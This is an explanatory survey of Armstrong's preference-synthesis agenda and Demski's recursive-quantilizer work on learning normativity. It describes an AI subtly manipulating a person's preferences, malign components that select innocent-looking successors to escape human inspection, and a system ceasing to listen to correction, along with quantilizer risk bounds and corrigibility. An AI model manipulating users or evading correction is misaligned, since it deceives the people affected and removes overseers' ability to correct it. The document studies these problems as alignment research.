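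The next step is to put the groups on a common scale and take their weighted sum. Armstrong thinks that outright contradictions are rarer than they seem, because a compromise is usually available. For example, an altruist with murderous tendencies could do charity work and play aggressive games online. He is more cautious with preferences about one's own identity, such as "I want to understand black holes" as opposed to "I want someone to understand black holes", because the first kind seems more fragile. In a sum, a large gain on one preference can make up for the complete loss of another. He therefore suggests combining identity preferences with a smoothed version of the minimum, so that the total depends mostly on whichever preference is doing worst.

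### How metapreferences change the weights

*Learning (meta-)preferences*, one of the posts that led up to the agenda, explains that a single layer of preferences seemed inadequate because, when a person's words and deeds conflict, nothing in the machine's design favours one over the other.

In the agenda, the machine first combines the metapreferences with one another, using the same method as for ordinary preferences, and then uses the result to raise or lower the weights of the preferences below them. Suppose the phone user's preference for sleep has a weight of 4 and their preference for scrolling a weight of 6. Without metapreferences, scrolling outweighs sleep. Their wish not to want the videos reverses this ranking only if it cuts the weight of scrolling by more than a third. Halving the weight lowers it to 3, which is enough, but cutting it by a fifth lowers it only to 4.8.

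Higher-level preferences therefore do not automatically win. Armstrong mentions a vague desire to meet some formal standard of behaviour, which need not override a strong love for a particular person. Under this rule, the man who was raised to think of rest as laziness might keep his Sunday in the garden, if his love of the garden is strong and his disapproval is mostly habit. But the rule also makes the outcome depend on a quantity that is hard to measure. For the phone user, the machine needs a measure of how strongly they disown the craving, on a scale that allows comparison with the craving itself, and the 30-day record of scrolling and requests for a lock does not contain that number.

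An earlier version of the proposal has a useful way of writing disapproval down. Each value v has a weight w(v) and an endorsement θ(v, R), between −1 and 1, of each possible reward R. Let R be a reward for being slim. "I want to be thin" endorses R, and "I want to be fat" endorses its negative. "I don't want to care about my weight" has a negative endorsement of both. The final weight of R is

max(0, Σ w(v)·θ(v, R)),

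with the sum running over all the person's values. Because the weight cannot fall below zero, disowning a desire can reduce it to nothing but cannot turn it into the opposite desire. If the phone user wishes they did not care about videos, the machine may ignore the videos, but it has no reason to treat each one as a harm.

Armstrong handles metapreferences about the synthesis itself separately. A philosopher might want higher levels to count for more, for instance, or simple principles to get extra weight. The machine combines these wishes by the default method, even when they include a wish not to use that method, and the result changes how it combines everything else. The fixed starting point guarantees that the process reaches an answer and prevents some loops. "I want a simple moral system" is itself a simple principle, so if it could give simple principles extra weight from the outset,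 it would increase its own weight.

For a similar reason, the proposal allows the metapreference "simple preferences should get extra weight" but not "the resulting utility function should be simple." The first changes a step in the calculation, so the machine can apply it before there is any result. The second constrains the result, which every other preference helps produce. It could be satisfied by discarding most of those preferences, since no utility function is simpler than one that gives everything the same value.

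Armstrong has the same complaint about reflective equilibrium, the state in which a person has revised their preferences and metapreferences until they are all consistent. He says in the interview that very simple preferences reach this state easily, so aiming for it risks losing things that people care about. He prefers a messier result that keeps as much as possible. In *A theory of human values*, another predecessor of the agenda, he describes his aim as a decent synthesis, and says he would defer to a particular theory of metaethics if someone gave compelling reasons to follow it. The procedure therefore corrects a person's factual mistakes but not their flaws of character. If the person is a bigot and has no metapreference against bigotry, the utility function will be bigoted too.

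### The sorting robot

*Toy model piece 2* proposes starting with an algorithm that stands in for the person and carrying out every step of the agenda on it. *Full toy model for preference learning* does this for a robot that sorts "rubes" (red cubes) and "bleggs" (blue eggs) from a conveyor belt into bins. Armstrong imagines that sloppy training has left the robot's preferences slightly inconsistent. For rubes, it prefers the right bin to the wrong bin with weight 20, the right bin to the floor with weight 12, and the floor to the wrong bin with weight 12. The last two imply a gap of 24 between the bins, but the robot's direct comparison gives 20.

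The synthesis looks for the values that come closest to satisfying all three. If the floor is worth 0, the right bin x and the wrong bin −x, the published figures follow from choosing x to minimise

20(2x − 20)² + 12(x − 12)² + 12(x − 12)²,

so that each mismatch counts in proportion to the weight of the preference behind it. The answer is x ≈ 10.46. The robot cares less about bleggs, and all the corresponding weights are 3 lower, which gives 8.60.

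The robot also weakly prefers a rube on the floor to one on the belt (weight 2) and weakly dislikes objects moving towards the exit (weight 1). For bleggs, the first preference disappears, because 2 minus 3 is below zero. The robot then has no way to compare bleggs on the belt with bleggs elsewhere, so the procedure sets the average value of each category to zero. This gives a blegg at the start of the belt a positive value for no good reason, which Armstrong acknowledges is odd.

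Armstrong then adds two metapreferences. The first, with weight 1, is that the preferences about rubes and bleggs should mirror each other. The second, with weight 2, is that only preferences involving the bins should matter. In this model, a metapreference adds to or subtracts from the weights below it instead of multiplying them.

| Preference | Rubes before | Rubes after | Bleggs before | Bleggs after |
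|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right bin over wrong bin | 20 | 19 | 17 | 18 |
| Right bin over floor | 12 | 11 | 9 | 10 |
| Floor over wrong bin | 12 | 11 | 9 | 10 |
| Floor over belt | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Value of the right bin (x) | 10.46 | 9.84 | 8.60 | 9.22 |

The last two values in the bottom row come from applying the same formula to the new weights. The first metapreference brings the two columns closer together but is too weak to make them equal, which would take a weight of 1.5. The second removes the belt from the utility function. Its weight of 2 is enough to do this, even though the belt contributed rewards as large as −4.44, because metapreferences act on the weights of preferences and not on the resulting rewards. The two belt preferences had weights of only 2 and 1.

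A third metapreference concerns the synthesis. The robot's answers vary slightly when someone rephrases a question, and it wants to reduce each weight by the standard deviation of those answers. This would lower the two values to 9 and 8.4. The final utility function moves closer to these figures the stronger the metapreference is relative to d, the standard procedure's default weight. The designers have to choose d, and if they set it high enough, a person's wishes about how to combine their preferences will hardly affect the outcome.

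Armstrong also gives the robot a colleague to show how identity preferences might work. Before they start, the robot says it doesn't mind which of them sorts the objects. Halfway through, it cares a good deal about not falling behind. If the robot has a metapreference for going by its future judgements, and believes these will be as even-handed as its present ones, the synthesis follows the metapreference but not the belief, and gives the robot a competitive utility function it did not expect. In the same way, a machine could follow a person's metapreference and reach a result that the person would have predicted to be wrong.

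Armstrong then considers objects that fit neither category. Purple cubes could count for nothing, count as partial rubes or go into a bin of their own, and he leaves the choice to machine learning, the designers' defaults or the robot's metapreferences. He also introduces objects that float, glow or change shape, and a button that stops them from appearing. A robot with the tidy utility function has no reason to press the button, since it can ignore the strange objects. If the belt term is kept, a cautious robot might press it, because any of these objects could be a rube on its way out of the room. The metapreference that tidied the utility function therefore also removed the robot's only reason for caution. Armstrong does not mention this, but it supports his general reluctance to discard preferences for the sake of neatness.

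The model shows that the arithmetic can work and that metapreferences can override some of the designers' defaults. It assumes that the symbols are already grounded, and Armstrong chose the metapreferences himself, including the one that repairs the awkward belt values. He had looked for an existing machine-learning agent to use instead but found none transparent enough. One commenter doubted that answers to questions are the right data to start from, because people find it hard to use a scale consistently when values differ by several orders of magnitude, and they may not notice when they fail.

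### A person with views on population ethics

Armstrong's other worked example describes a more realistic person, who has not thought hard about population ethics. They have a vague preference for total utilitarianism, which judges a world by the sum of everyone's wellbeing. They also care about equality and have a stock of good and bad examples from history, novels and films. Their only relevant metapreference is for simple theories.

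The machine predicts how the person would respond to some well-known arguments. One is the mere addition argument, which says that adding people whose lives are worth living does not make a world worse, and neither does then equalizing everyone's wellbeing at a slightly higher average. Repeating these steps leads to the repugnant conclusion that a vast population with lives barely worth living is better than a smaller, flourishing one. The person accepts the argument's logic but recoils from the conclusion, and most of the examples they can think of also count against it.

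In the synthesis, the preference for simplicity strengthens total utilitarianism, because the argument for it is simple and persuasive. But the argument has no force from an egalitarian point of view, so only part of the simplicity preference's weight is added. With invented weights of 6 for total utilitarianism, 3 for equality and 3 for simplicity, total utilitarianism would gain 3 × 6/9 = 2, rising to 8. The machine then adds a third term, a best fit to the person's examples, which mostly favours the worst off. Since the three terms have similar weights, the utility function favours worlds that do well on all of them and rules out those that maximise one at the expense of the others.

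Armstrong acknowledges that he chose much of this himself. He picked the arguments because philosophers find them important, and a different selection or order could produce a different utility function. He could also have calculated the share for simplicity differently.

The weights mean little until the three terms share a scale, and his provisional solution is to stretch or shrink each utility function u so that

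V(best policy for u) − V(worst policy for u) = 1,

with V measuring value by u itself. A commenter pointed out how much depends on what counts as the best policy. If it means anything physically possible, a utilitarian could fill the universe with pleasure. If it means what one person could do with an equal share of the universe, the range is about eight billion times smaller. Armstrong chose what the person could realistically achieve, but then two people who differ only in ability would get different utility functions. The scale also changes over time. A goal that tomorrow will settle has most of its range today, and if the machine waits until the day after, it will stretch the small differences that remain to fill the whole scale. He defended the method only as better than the alternatives he knew.

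Another reader questioned whether keeping every preference makes the result safer. A utility function might have a thousand terms, each meant to range from 0 to 1, but a mistake could let one of them reach a million if the world is full of paperclips. The machine would then make paperclips, whatever the other 999 terms contain. Armstrong agreed, and thought a smoothed minimum would handle such a mistake better than a sum. He still held that throwing terms away is a bad idea, and called keeping them necessary but not sufficient.

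### Modelling people as they want to be modelled

Charlie Steiner was sympathetic to the agenda but argued in *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"* that it breaks the problem into the wrong parts. He compared it to early image recognition, in which people designed features by hand until much larger models with more computing power did better without them. He would rather work out what an algorithm needs to see people as people do.

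Steiner doesn't think that prediction alone is enough to learn human values. People describe one another in terms of beliefs and desires, which is more abstract than biology but less abstract than population statistics. A machine trained only to predict will tend to describe people at a lower level, and may then apply human concepts to new situations in ways that no human would. For example, someone who wants to "stay healthy" might be happy to become a cyborg, but a machine that had recorded the wish as a list of facts about organs would try to prevent it.

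He is also wary of relying on metapreferences for guidance. People often say things about how to reason about values that would be disastrous if a machine acted on them, and as he reads it, the agenda repeatedly relies on one-off questions to elicit metapreferences, without building a lasting model of the person. If Alice says on Monday that logic should overrule feeling, and on Tuesday that her feelings are usually right, a model of Alice could explain both remarks by her mood, while a procedure that only collects answers has to give each one a weight.

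The alternative he proposed in discussion with Armstrong starts from the observation that people are clusters of atoms and have preferences only under some model of them. The utility function therefore belongs to the machine's model of the person, and there are no further "actual preferences" to check it against. The task is to model people "as they want to be modeled". Armstrong largely agreed, and said this was why he speaks of synthesising a utility function instead of learning one. But the proposal gives metapreferences a bigger role than Armstrong's agenda does. The phone user's wish not to want the videos would help determine which description of the user is right, including whether the craving counts as a preference at all. The difficulty is that a machine needs some model of a person to find out how they want to be modeled.

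Steiner later returned to these questions in a series of posts called "Reducing Goodhart". Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops being a good measure when people start to optimise it. In value learning, the usual worry is that a machine will optimise an imperfect copy of someone's true values. That worry needs restating if there are no true values to copy, and Steiner restates it in terms of conflicts between different reasonable models of the same person.

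### Preferences about the procedure's own verdict

The agenda requires metapreferences to have an order, so that each refers only to those below it, but people's metapreferences don't always fit such an order. For example, "All simple metapreferences should count for less" is itself a simple metapreference, so it reduces its own weight, which in turn weakens the reduction. Armstrong hopes that methods for reasoning under logical uncertainty can deal with outright paradoxes, but he leaves self-reference as an open problem.

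A reader of the earlier version suggested assigning every value to a numbered level, with each level judging only the one below, and taking the limit as the number of levels grows. This gives an answer if a person's approval of a desire stops changing after a few levels, but fails if approval keeps alternating. For example, the phone user might disapprove of their craving, then disapprove of being so hard on themselves, then disapprove of making excuses, and so on without end.

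Armstrong was more worried that when a machine tells people "this is what you really prefer", many will say no simply because a machine told them so. This resembles a preference for rejecting any utility function any such process computes. He compares it to preferences about how one achieves something rather than what one achieves, since the person may not object to the function's content. Involving people in building the function might help, and so might revising a first draft with them.

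Armstrong also suggested that if the designers were confident the utility function was safe, they might want the machine to "subtly manipulate" the person's preferences towards that function. A commenter asked why the machine should not just let people change the function when they object, and pointed out that anyone who discovered the manipulation would trust the machine less. The suggestion also fits badly with the rest of the agenda, which limits the machine to short hypothetical questions so that it does not influence the answers.

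Wei Dai raised a related concern that if the machine takes a person's metapreferences as they are and fixes the result, it may lock in views that the person has hardly thought about. Armstrong accepts that most people have not thought deeply about how to combine their preferences, and that the designers may therefore have to use their own judgement. He leaves some room for growth, since a person can keep learning facts, and a wish such as "if anarchism makes humanity flourish most, I want to be an anarchist" can lead to new views without any change in the utility function. He admits that moral change beyond this is hard to preserve. In the discussion of the population-ethics example, the commenter who had questioned the scaling proposed keeping the options open, and using a synthesis only as a second best if time or competition forced a choice.

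### From synthesis to concept extrapolation

Armstrong gave the route a little over a 10% chance of leading to safe AI, and a 95% chance that some of its ideas would help other approaches. His later work, which he calls concept extrapolation, concentrated on the problem of the purple cubes, or how to carry a concept or goal over into situations its original definition did not anticipate. In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), he connects this work to Nate Soares's concern that AI systems may reach a point where their abilities generalise more easily than their values. He sees many gains in ability as improvements in a system's model of the world. If the model changes while the goals keep their old definitions, the result could go badly wrong, but he regards part of the alignment problem as solved if the goals change along with the model.

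Armstrong reuses the rubes and bleggs example in slides for a later talk, where a dark red, furry egg containing vanadium illustrates "model splintering", in which the features that used to define a category no longer occur together. The slides treat moralities in the same way, with honour-based, religious and utilitarian outlooks agreeing on many conclusions while using incompatible concepts. Dai raised much the same difficulty about conscious experience, and it needs an answer whether or not anyone adds up a person's preferences and metapreferences.

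Nobody seems to have carried out the full synthesis for a real person. The sorting robot is the most complete version, and Armstrong supplied its preferences, its metapreferences and all their weights by hand.

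## Demski's proposal: learning from feedback at every level

Armstrong's synthesis depends on rules that designers fix in advance, such as how far a metapreference can lower the weight of a desire. Abram Demski, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI alignment non-profit, wanted a system that could learn such rules from people. He set out this aim in *Learning Normativity* (2020) and thought Armstrong's agenda needed this groundwork, though he acknowledged that Armstrong might disagree.

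Demski starts from the loss function, a rule that scores how badly a learning system is doing so that training can bring the score down. Suppose the designers of the phone user's assistant write a loss function that counts the hours of sleep lost. An assistant that optimises hard for this might cancel the user's evening plans. The usual remedy is value learning, but the designers then have to specify how the assistant learns, and a mistake in that specification can do as much damage. For example, if the assistant treats whatever the user says they value as final, it can score well by talking them into wanting whatever is easiest to provide. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that behaviour alone will not reveal the mistake.

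The designers could go up another level and have the assistant learn how to learn. Armstrong responds to the impossibility result in this way, by proposing to give the learner the right information in advance. Demski points out that this information also has to come from people, and that someone must specify how the machine should extract it. Each move up leaves something new to specify, but it also helps, because people can usually say something useful about the new level even when they cannot define it exactly. Demski therefore wants a system that learns at every level at once, so that nobody has to get any single level exactly right.

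### Learning without a gold standard

Demski uses "normativity" to mean correct behaviour, roughly what people mean by "should". His main example is how children learn to speak. They hear speech full of mistakes, yet they learn to tell mistakes from correct usage. Adults can correct them and state some rules of grammar, but the corrections are sometimes wrong and nobody can state all the rules. There is no gold standard, meaning no source of answers good enough to judge all the others by. Nearly everyone still learns to speak, and some people end up speaking better than their teachers.

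A reviewer who signs as Jérémy, working with Adam Shimi and Joe Collman, questioned this example in 2021. He argued that language has no single correct usage to approach, because a news report and a fantasy novel follow different norms, and official rules of usage often serve social or political ends. A system could beat people at many kinds of writing without coming closer to any one ideal. The objection weakens the example more than the agenda, since Demski describes norms as the outcome of complex negotiation between people. But it leaves open whether there is one thing for the system to learn.

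In principle, a learner that reasons by probability doesn't need a gold standard. It can update its beliefs about one thing by observing another. This works only if its prior, the set of probabilities it starts with, is good. The designers could copy the prior from people, which Demski thinks would get "99% of the way there". Metapreferences are needed for the rest, because people do not fully endorse their own reactions. For example, an assistant that copied the phone user's way of thinking would also copy the user's belief that one more video won't hurt.

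### Four levels of feedback

In *Four Motivations for Learning Normativity* (2021), Demski says that first-level information is about the matter at hand, second-level information is about the value function, and third-level information is about how to learn the value function. The table adds a fourth level and gives a remark from the phone user for each level.

| Level | What the feedback is about | What the phone user might say |
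|---|---|---|
| 1 | An action or its result | "You should have locked the app last night." |
| 2 | How to value results | "Videos I watched only because I couldn't stop don't count as good for me." |
| 3 | How to learn what the user values | "Take what I ask for at breakfast more seriously than what I ask for after eleven." |
| 4 | How to judge ways of learning | "Don't choose the way of reading me that gets the fewest complaints. When I'm tired I don't bother to complain." |

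The wish not to want the videos fits best on the second level, because it bears on whether satisfying the craving counts as a benefit. It might also be a third-level reason to discount requests made at midnight. Demski's levels need not match the order of Jeffrey's formulas, since Demski orders what the machine has to learn and Jeffrey orders what the person prefers. Someone with no metapreferences could still give third-level feedback, such as "I mumble when I'm tired, so check what I said". The system does not have to sort remarks into levels, as long as it can use each kind.

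There are infinitely many levels, but the phone user will give only a limited amount of feedback. They might comment on a hundred evenings, make five remarks of the third kind and one of the fourth. Demski therefore requires sharing between levels, so that what the system learns on one level informs the others. A preference for simple explanations and a warning against exploiting tiredness are both useful at almost every level. An assistant that has learned not to ask for permission at one in the morning, when the user will agree to anything, should also not treat a tired user's approval as a reason to adopt a value function. Without sharing, the higher levels would stay uncertain and hold up learning below them. For example, the assistant can learn little from a midnight request if it does not know whether such requests count.

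### Feedback that may be wrong

Any single piece of feedback may be mistaken, so Demski wants people to be able to express doubt when giving it. In a Jeffrey update, the person states the probability the system should end up with. Suppose the assistant thinks there is a 20% chance that it was right to lock the app last night, and the user says they are 90% sure it was. A Jeffrey update moves the assistant to 90%, whatever it believed before. With "virtual evidence", the user states only how strongly their remark counts. If the remark is nine times as likely when the lock was right as when it was wrong, the odds rise from 1:4 to 9:4, a probability of about 69%. Demski prefers virtual evidence because the person does not have to decide what the system should conclude. With either method, later evidence can still overturn the remark.

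Doubt about what a remark means is more complicated than doubt about whether it is true. When people call something weird, they often mean only that it is unusual, but sometimes they mean that it is bad. When they say they don't understand a proposal, they may mean that they don't endorse it. Demski wants the system to hold several hypotheses about what a remark meant and revise them as it learns about the person. If the phone user snaps "leave me alone" at midnight, the assistant may at first take it as a complaint about the lock. After a few weeks, it might conclude that the user objects to the cheerful tone of the reminders. The system should also be able to learn that a whole type of feedback is unreliable, for instance that a person's judgment is worse just before lunch.

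Old feedback should also remain useful when the system's concepts change. If a learner decides that the distinction between fruit and vegetables is useless in both botany and cooking, it should not discard everything it learned from labels that used the distinction.

### Feedback on how the system reasons

Sometimes an assistant does the right thing for a bad reason. Suppose it locks the app at eleven because it has learned that the user gives higher ratings when rested. The user doesn't mind the lock but would object to the reasoning, which in another situation might lead the assistant to flatter them. Demski calls this kind of objection process-level feedback. He thinks feedback on results alone can never eliminate manipulation, because the hypothesis that a person's values are whatever their feedback indicates predicts the feedback very well. When a reader asked whether this had been proven,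 Demski said it had not, and that he had looked for a citation and found none.

It might seem enough for the user to strike out bad hypotheses one at a time. Demski shows why this fails, using an idealised learner that treats every possible computer program as a hypothesis. Here is a small version with three hypotheses about where to find the user's real wishes:

- in what they say after midnight (probability 25%);
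- in what they say when tired (25%);
- in what they say when rested (50%).

Suppose the user rejects one of the learner's hypotheses, and the learner removes it and scales up the probabilities of the others to total 100%. A second hypothesis with nearly the same fault then rises from 25% to 33%, so the user's objection has made it more likely. Demski therefore requires the system to generalise from process-level feedback and to lower its confidence in hypotheses that resemble the rejected one.

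A second set of hypotheses, about which of the first set are bad, would provide this generalisation. But the second set could also contain bad hypotheses, and the user could not object to them. Demski therefore asks for whole-process feedback, in which people can criticise any part of the system that can change its behaviour, including the part that handles criticism. This makes the mathematics circular, because the system's confidence in a hypothesis may depend on that hypothesis's own claims about which hypotheses to trust. When an observation changes the system's confidence in one hypothesis, its confidence in any hypotheses that the first one supports or opposes changes too. Demski suspects that this must break the usual rule for updating probabilities.

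One reader proposed a component that reads a log of the system's thoughts, judges them and modifies the system, including the component itself. The reader guessed that a couple of people could get it working in a few years of part-time effort. Demski agreed that this requirement alone might not be a long-term obstacle, but he thought it would be difficult to meet all the requirements together.

People would also need to see the reasoning they judge. Demski concedes that without much better tools for looking inside AI systems, people could label only very simple examples, and the system would have to extend those labels to reasoning that nobody can follow.

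### Quantilizers

To show that his requirements are not impossible, Demski sketches a design built from quantilizers. A quantilizer optimises only mildly. It needs a scoring rule V, a trusted distribution S over possible outputs, and a fraction q. It ranks the outputs in S by V, keeps the top fraction q, and picks one of those at random.

For example, suppose S consists of 10,000 equally likely plans for the evening, of the kind the phone user's friends might suggest, and V scores a plan by how long the user will sleep. One of the plans, a double dose of sleeping tablets, is dangerous and scores highest. A system that maximised V would choose it every time. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 picks at random from the top 100 plans, so it chooses the tablets one time in a hundred. Picking at random from all the plans would choose them one time in 10,000.

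The general bound follows from the same reasoning. Write S(x) for the probability of output x in the trusted distribution, and c(x), which is never negative, for the harm that x would do. The expected cost of drawing from S is

C = Σ S(x)·c(x).

The outputs that the quantilizer keeps had a total probability of q. When it draws only from these, each becomes 1/q times as likely as before, and all the others have probability zero. If Q(x) is the probability that the quantilizer picks x, then Q(x) ≤ S(x)/q for every x, and so

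Σ Q(x)·c(x) ≤ (1/q)·Σ S(x)·c(x) = C/q.

With q = 0.01, the quantilizer's expected harm is at most 100 times that of the trusted distribution S. If a random draw from S has a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe, the quantilizer has at most a one-in-10,000 chance. If the chance under S is already 1 in 100, the bound is 1, which guarantees nothing.

The bound holds however bad V is, which is why Demski thought quantilizers suited a setting where no scoring rule is perfect. But it relies entirely on S being trustworthy. A smaller q gives more optimisation and a weaker guarantee, and with q = 1 the system just draws from S.

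### Quantilizers that choose quantilizers

Someone still has to supply V, S and q, but Demski wants the system to learn all three. In his first version, the quantilizer chooses among bundles (V, S, q, o). Each bundle contains a scoring rule V for bundles, a trusted distribution S over bundles, a fraction q, and an ordinary output o, such as a plan for the evening.

In each step, the quantilizer draws three bundles, takes V from the first, S from the second and q from the third, and uses them to select a new bundle. The new bundles are the inputs to the next round, so each round's results determine how the quantilizer judges bundles in the next. Running n rounds requires 3ⁿ starting bundles, or 243 for five rounds. The process continues until three bundles drawn from the current distribution produce a new bundle with that same distribution. Demski calls this a stationary distribution, and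 it replaces an infinite series of levels with a condition on a single distribution. The system then draws one bundle from it and carries out the plan o.

Many distributions satisfy the condition, and some would be useless or dangerous. People influence which one the system reaches by affecting its starting distribution. When they object to a bundle, the system lowers its confidence in every starting distribution that tends to lead to that bundle.

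Remarks at each of the four levels then become evidence about bundles. "You should have locked the app" counts against bundles whose plan leaves it open. The remark about compulsive viewing counts against bundles whose V treats such viewing as a benefit. The third-level remark counts against bundles whose V gives higher scores to other bundles' scoring rules if those rules fit the midnight requests. The fourth-level remark applies in the same way, one step further back. Process-level feedback works because V can take the program code of other bundles as input and give a low score to anything suspicious.

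Demski marked this version against his own list.

| Requirement | Demski's verdict on the first version |
|---|---|
| No perfect feedback | Not addressed directly |
| Uncertain feedback | Left out, but easy to add |
| Reinterpretable feedback | A big failing |
| No perfect loss function | Very significantly addressed |
| Learning at all levels | Very significantly addressed |
| Sharing between levels | Significantly addressed |
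| Process-level feedback | Significantly addressed |
| Whole-process feedback | Somewhat addressed |
| Generalising from process-level feedback | Significantly addressed |

Reinterpretation fails because someone has to translate each remark into an update about bundles, and that translation never changes. The assistant may learn that "leave me alone" refers to its tone, but the update it made when the user first said it does not change.

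Whole-process feedback could fail if the starting distribution contains malign bundles, meaning ones that work towards ends of their own. These bundles could select successors that look innocent but contain subtle faults, and then disappear, so people examining the final distribution would find nothing to object to. People could remove malign bundles from the starting distribution one by one, but the system would have nothing to generalise from, because nothing above that distribution selected them.

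### Listening and reinterpreting

In *Recursive Quantilizers II*, published later the same year, Demski tried to repair both faults. The new version selects among question-answering systems, which can answer ordinary questions and also supply a scoring rule or a trusted distribution when asked for one. People provide the first trusted distribution and scoring rule, and the question-answering systems provide them in every later round.

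He also divides reinterpretation into two competing demands. People must never lose the ability to correct the system, but the system must be free to reinterpret their feedback completely. With total freedom, an assistant could decide that every objection was really praise. Demski proposes taking all feedback literally in the first round and, in later rounds, using what the selected systems have learned about people. If the phone user says "never ignore me when I say stop", the first round eliminates systems that ignore "stop". It can also eliminate systems that fail to mark down others for ignoring it. In later rounds, the selected systems can work out what the user tends to mean by "stop".

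Demski concludes that the result depends fully on the literal feedback and fully on the more careful reading. This seems too strong, because he also hopes for a basin of attraction, a range of starting points that all lead to roughly the same good result. Inside such a basin, changing the literal feedback makes little difference to the result, so the literal feedback matters mainly for which basin the process starts in.

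The ideal version assumes unlimited computing power and receives all the feedback at the start. In practice, Demski would alternate rounds of selection with rounds in which a model that needs less computing power learns to imitate the results, and people would add feedback as they watched. He admits there is a serious risk that a half-trained system would stop listening to people on matters where it is confident they are wrong.

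A reviewer for the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of research in the field, described the difficulty as a dilemma. If the order of feedback matters, bad early feedback can lock the system into a bad way of interpreting everything that follows. If the order does not matter, the system cannot improve its interpretation over time. Demski answered that the system could restart its training whenever it receives new feedback. All feedback would then enter the first round on equal terms, and the best interpretation would still determine the final result. He accepted that constant restarts would be impractical and offered the idea only to prove that the dilemma is avoidable. The reviewer still could not see how it worked, and the exchange ended there.

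### How the risk builds up

By the end of the same post, Demski doubted that quantilizers were the right starting point. Their guarantee weakens with each additional round. Suppose the people's trusted distribution has a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe, q is 0.01 throughout, and each round's results become the next round's trusted distribution. The bound on that chance rises to 1 in 10,000 after one round, 1 in 100 after two, and 1 after three.

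The risk might stay small if every round made the systems much better at spotting danger. If the first round carried a risk of 1 in 1,000 and each later round carried half the risk of the one before, the total would stay below 1 in 500. But Demski had no argument that the improvement would be large enough. A comment below the post suggests continuing only if each round reduces the risk enough, with earlier systems estimating the risk, but a single bad estimate could then cause the catastrophe.

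Random choice can also make the process drift. A poor scoring rule picked by chance leads to a poor system, which helps choose the next one, and nothing in the process automatically corrects this. There are also many coherent sets of values besides the phone user's, each with its own basin. Say that one in a billion systems in the trusted distribution shares the user's values, while a hundred in a billion have some other stable set. To pick out the right ones, q has to be about one in a billion, and the bound is then 100, which guarantees nothing. Finding the right values would then depend almost entirely on the trusted distribution, which people have to supply.

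The same comment proposes starting from a system that is already good and sampling only small changes to it, so that disastrous changes need to be rare only among those small changes. It adds that "small" is hard to define, because a slightly altered system might keep the user's values and differ only in preferring a successor with the opposite ones.

### Can people give feedback this high up?

The newsletter's reviewer thought the scheme relied on people giving good feedback at arbitrarily high levels, and doubted that they could. When people think in general terms, they often miss things that a concrete case would bring to mind. The phone user might tell the assistant to ignore every request made after eleven without remembering the night their father was in hospital.

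Demski replied that the system should be able to handle feedback at any level but does not need to receive it at every level. The reviewer asked what use that ability was if the feedback never came, and whether Demski would accept a limit of five levels if people turned out to be incapable of a sixth. Demski said it would depend on why they were incapable. If they could not hold that many levels in mind, the system should reason as though it had the feedback they would give with better memories, to the extent that they consider people with better memories to be better reasoners.

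He also described how a third-level remark would affect the other levels. A question-answering system has to store its answers compactly, so correcting one judgement will usually change related judgements elsewhere. The remark is also an example of good fourth-level judgement, since a sound way of judging how to learn would have produced it. A sound fifth level would in turn rate that fourth level as good, and the same applies at each higher level.

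People's reasoning also provides evidence about higher levels, since someone who habitually reasons in a certain way probably endorses it. Demski adds that the system would have to learn where this inference fails. It fails for the phone user, who thinks "just one more" most nights but would reject that reasoning the next morning. The assistant needs feedback that distinguishes habit from endorsement to recognise this as an exception. Whether any learned interpretation can supply that distinction without a normative assumption is a separate problem.

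Higher levels may be easier to learn, because the principles that apply there, such as preferring simple hypotheses or distrusting manipulation, are few and general. But mistakes there affect every level below. Jérémy points out that combining all the levels in one learner assumes that they contain a finite amount of useful information, and that lessons don't keep getting more important at higher levels. He adds that a system that examines itself depends heavily on its starting point, and that different self-examining systems may reach different conclusions. He does not consider this a flaw in a research agenda, which is meant to describe open problems.

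### Would something simpler do?

The reviewer also thought the requirements were stronger than necessary. A system that understands reasonably well what it means to be helpful might be good enough, and much of the benefit could come from treating feedback as uncertain, which Boltzmann rationality, the standard model of noisy choice, already does. A simple training method can also produce a system that interprets people more subtly than the assumptions built into the method would suggest.

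Demski gave Boltzmann rationality as an example. He said it works well enough for current systems, but because it treats the most common choice as the most valued one, a much more powerful system that relied on it would get people's values badly wrong. He expected any fixed way of interpreting feedback to fail in a sufficiently powerful system. The reviewer agreed about such systems but expected a fixed method to work for less powerful ones, even those well beyond human ability, which could then help design their successors. The reviewer also thought people could notice and repair failures in the meantime, for instance by restricting a system to a list of approved situations and extending the list over time. Demski answered that even a system slightly cleverer than any person could do great harm with slightly wrong values, and that people might misjudge how clever it was. They disagreed largely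 about how much time people would have to correct a system after its method of interpreting feedback began to fail.

Two existing ideas come close to Demski's. In one, proposed by a commenter, the system assumes that people choose their words to communicate something. If the phone user asks for a lock "on work nights", the assistant can infer that they want the app unlocked on Saturday, since otherwise they would have left those words out. Demski thought his own model badly needed this, but he did not want to build in a theory of communication that the system could never revise. The commenter suggested letting the system treat its own code as another message from its designers, which it could reinterpret, and agreed that there was almost no theory to support this.

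The other is iterated amplification, Paul Christiano's proposal for training an AI system to imitate what a person could work out with many assistants. In the ideal version, each person in a tree answers a question by passing smaller questions to others, who do the same. Demski noticed that the imitative form of amplification already accepts feedback at all levels in one sense, because the system learns to answer questions of every kind, including how to learn human values. But these answers affect the result only if the person at the top thinks to ask for them and uses them well. That person could also spend forever asking how to ask questions. Keeping people in charge of every step may make amplification safer but also limit it to the ways of breaking up problems that people can think of.

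Recursive quantilizers would let the system replace human methods of reasoning with better ones, as long as it approves the change by standards it first learned from people. Demski wanted a theory that nobody could expect to beat. If someone could say what a better method does differently, they could tell the system, and it would take that into account. Supporters of amplification replied that a large enough tree of people could do the same, but less efficiently.

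### After the quantilizers

Later posts in Demski's series *Pointing at Normativity* discuss meaning, agency and judgement. One of them, "Complete Feedback", returns to the idea that no part of a system should be beyond correction, and expresses it through logical induction. In this theory, a system's beliefs are the prices in a market where betting strategies, called "traders", bet on which statements are true. Demski calls feedback complete if the people training the system can add any trader to the market. Feedback in ordinary reinforcement learning is only partial, because the system receives rewards and observations and forms its other beliefs from them. The phone user can reward the assistant for locking the app, but cannot directly correct its belief that they enjoy the third hour of videos. With complete feedback, they could add a trader that bets against that belief.

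Traders bet on statements and not on one another, but Demski argues that a trader can still affect the influence the market gives another trader by working out all of that trader's bets and countering them. He describes complete feedback as a simple and weak notion of corrigibility, the property of accepting correction. It guarantees that the user's objection can enter the system at any point, but not that the system will understand it. The last post in the series is "Judgements: Merging Prediction & Evidence".

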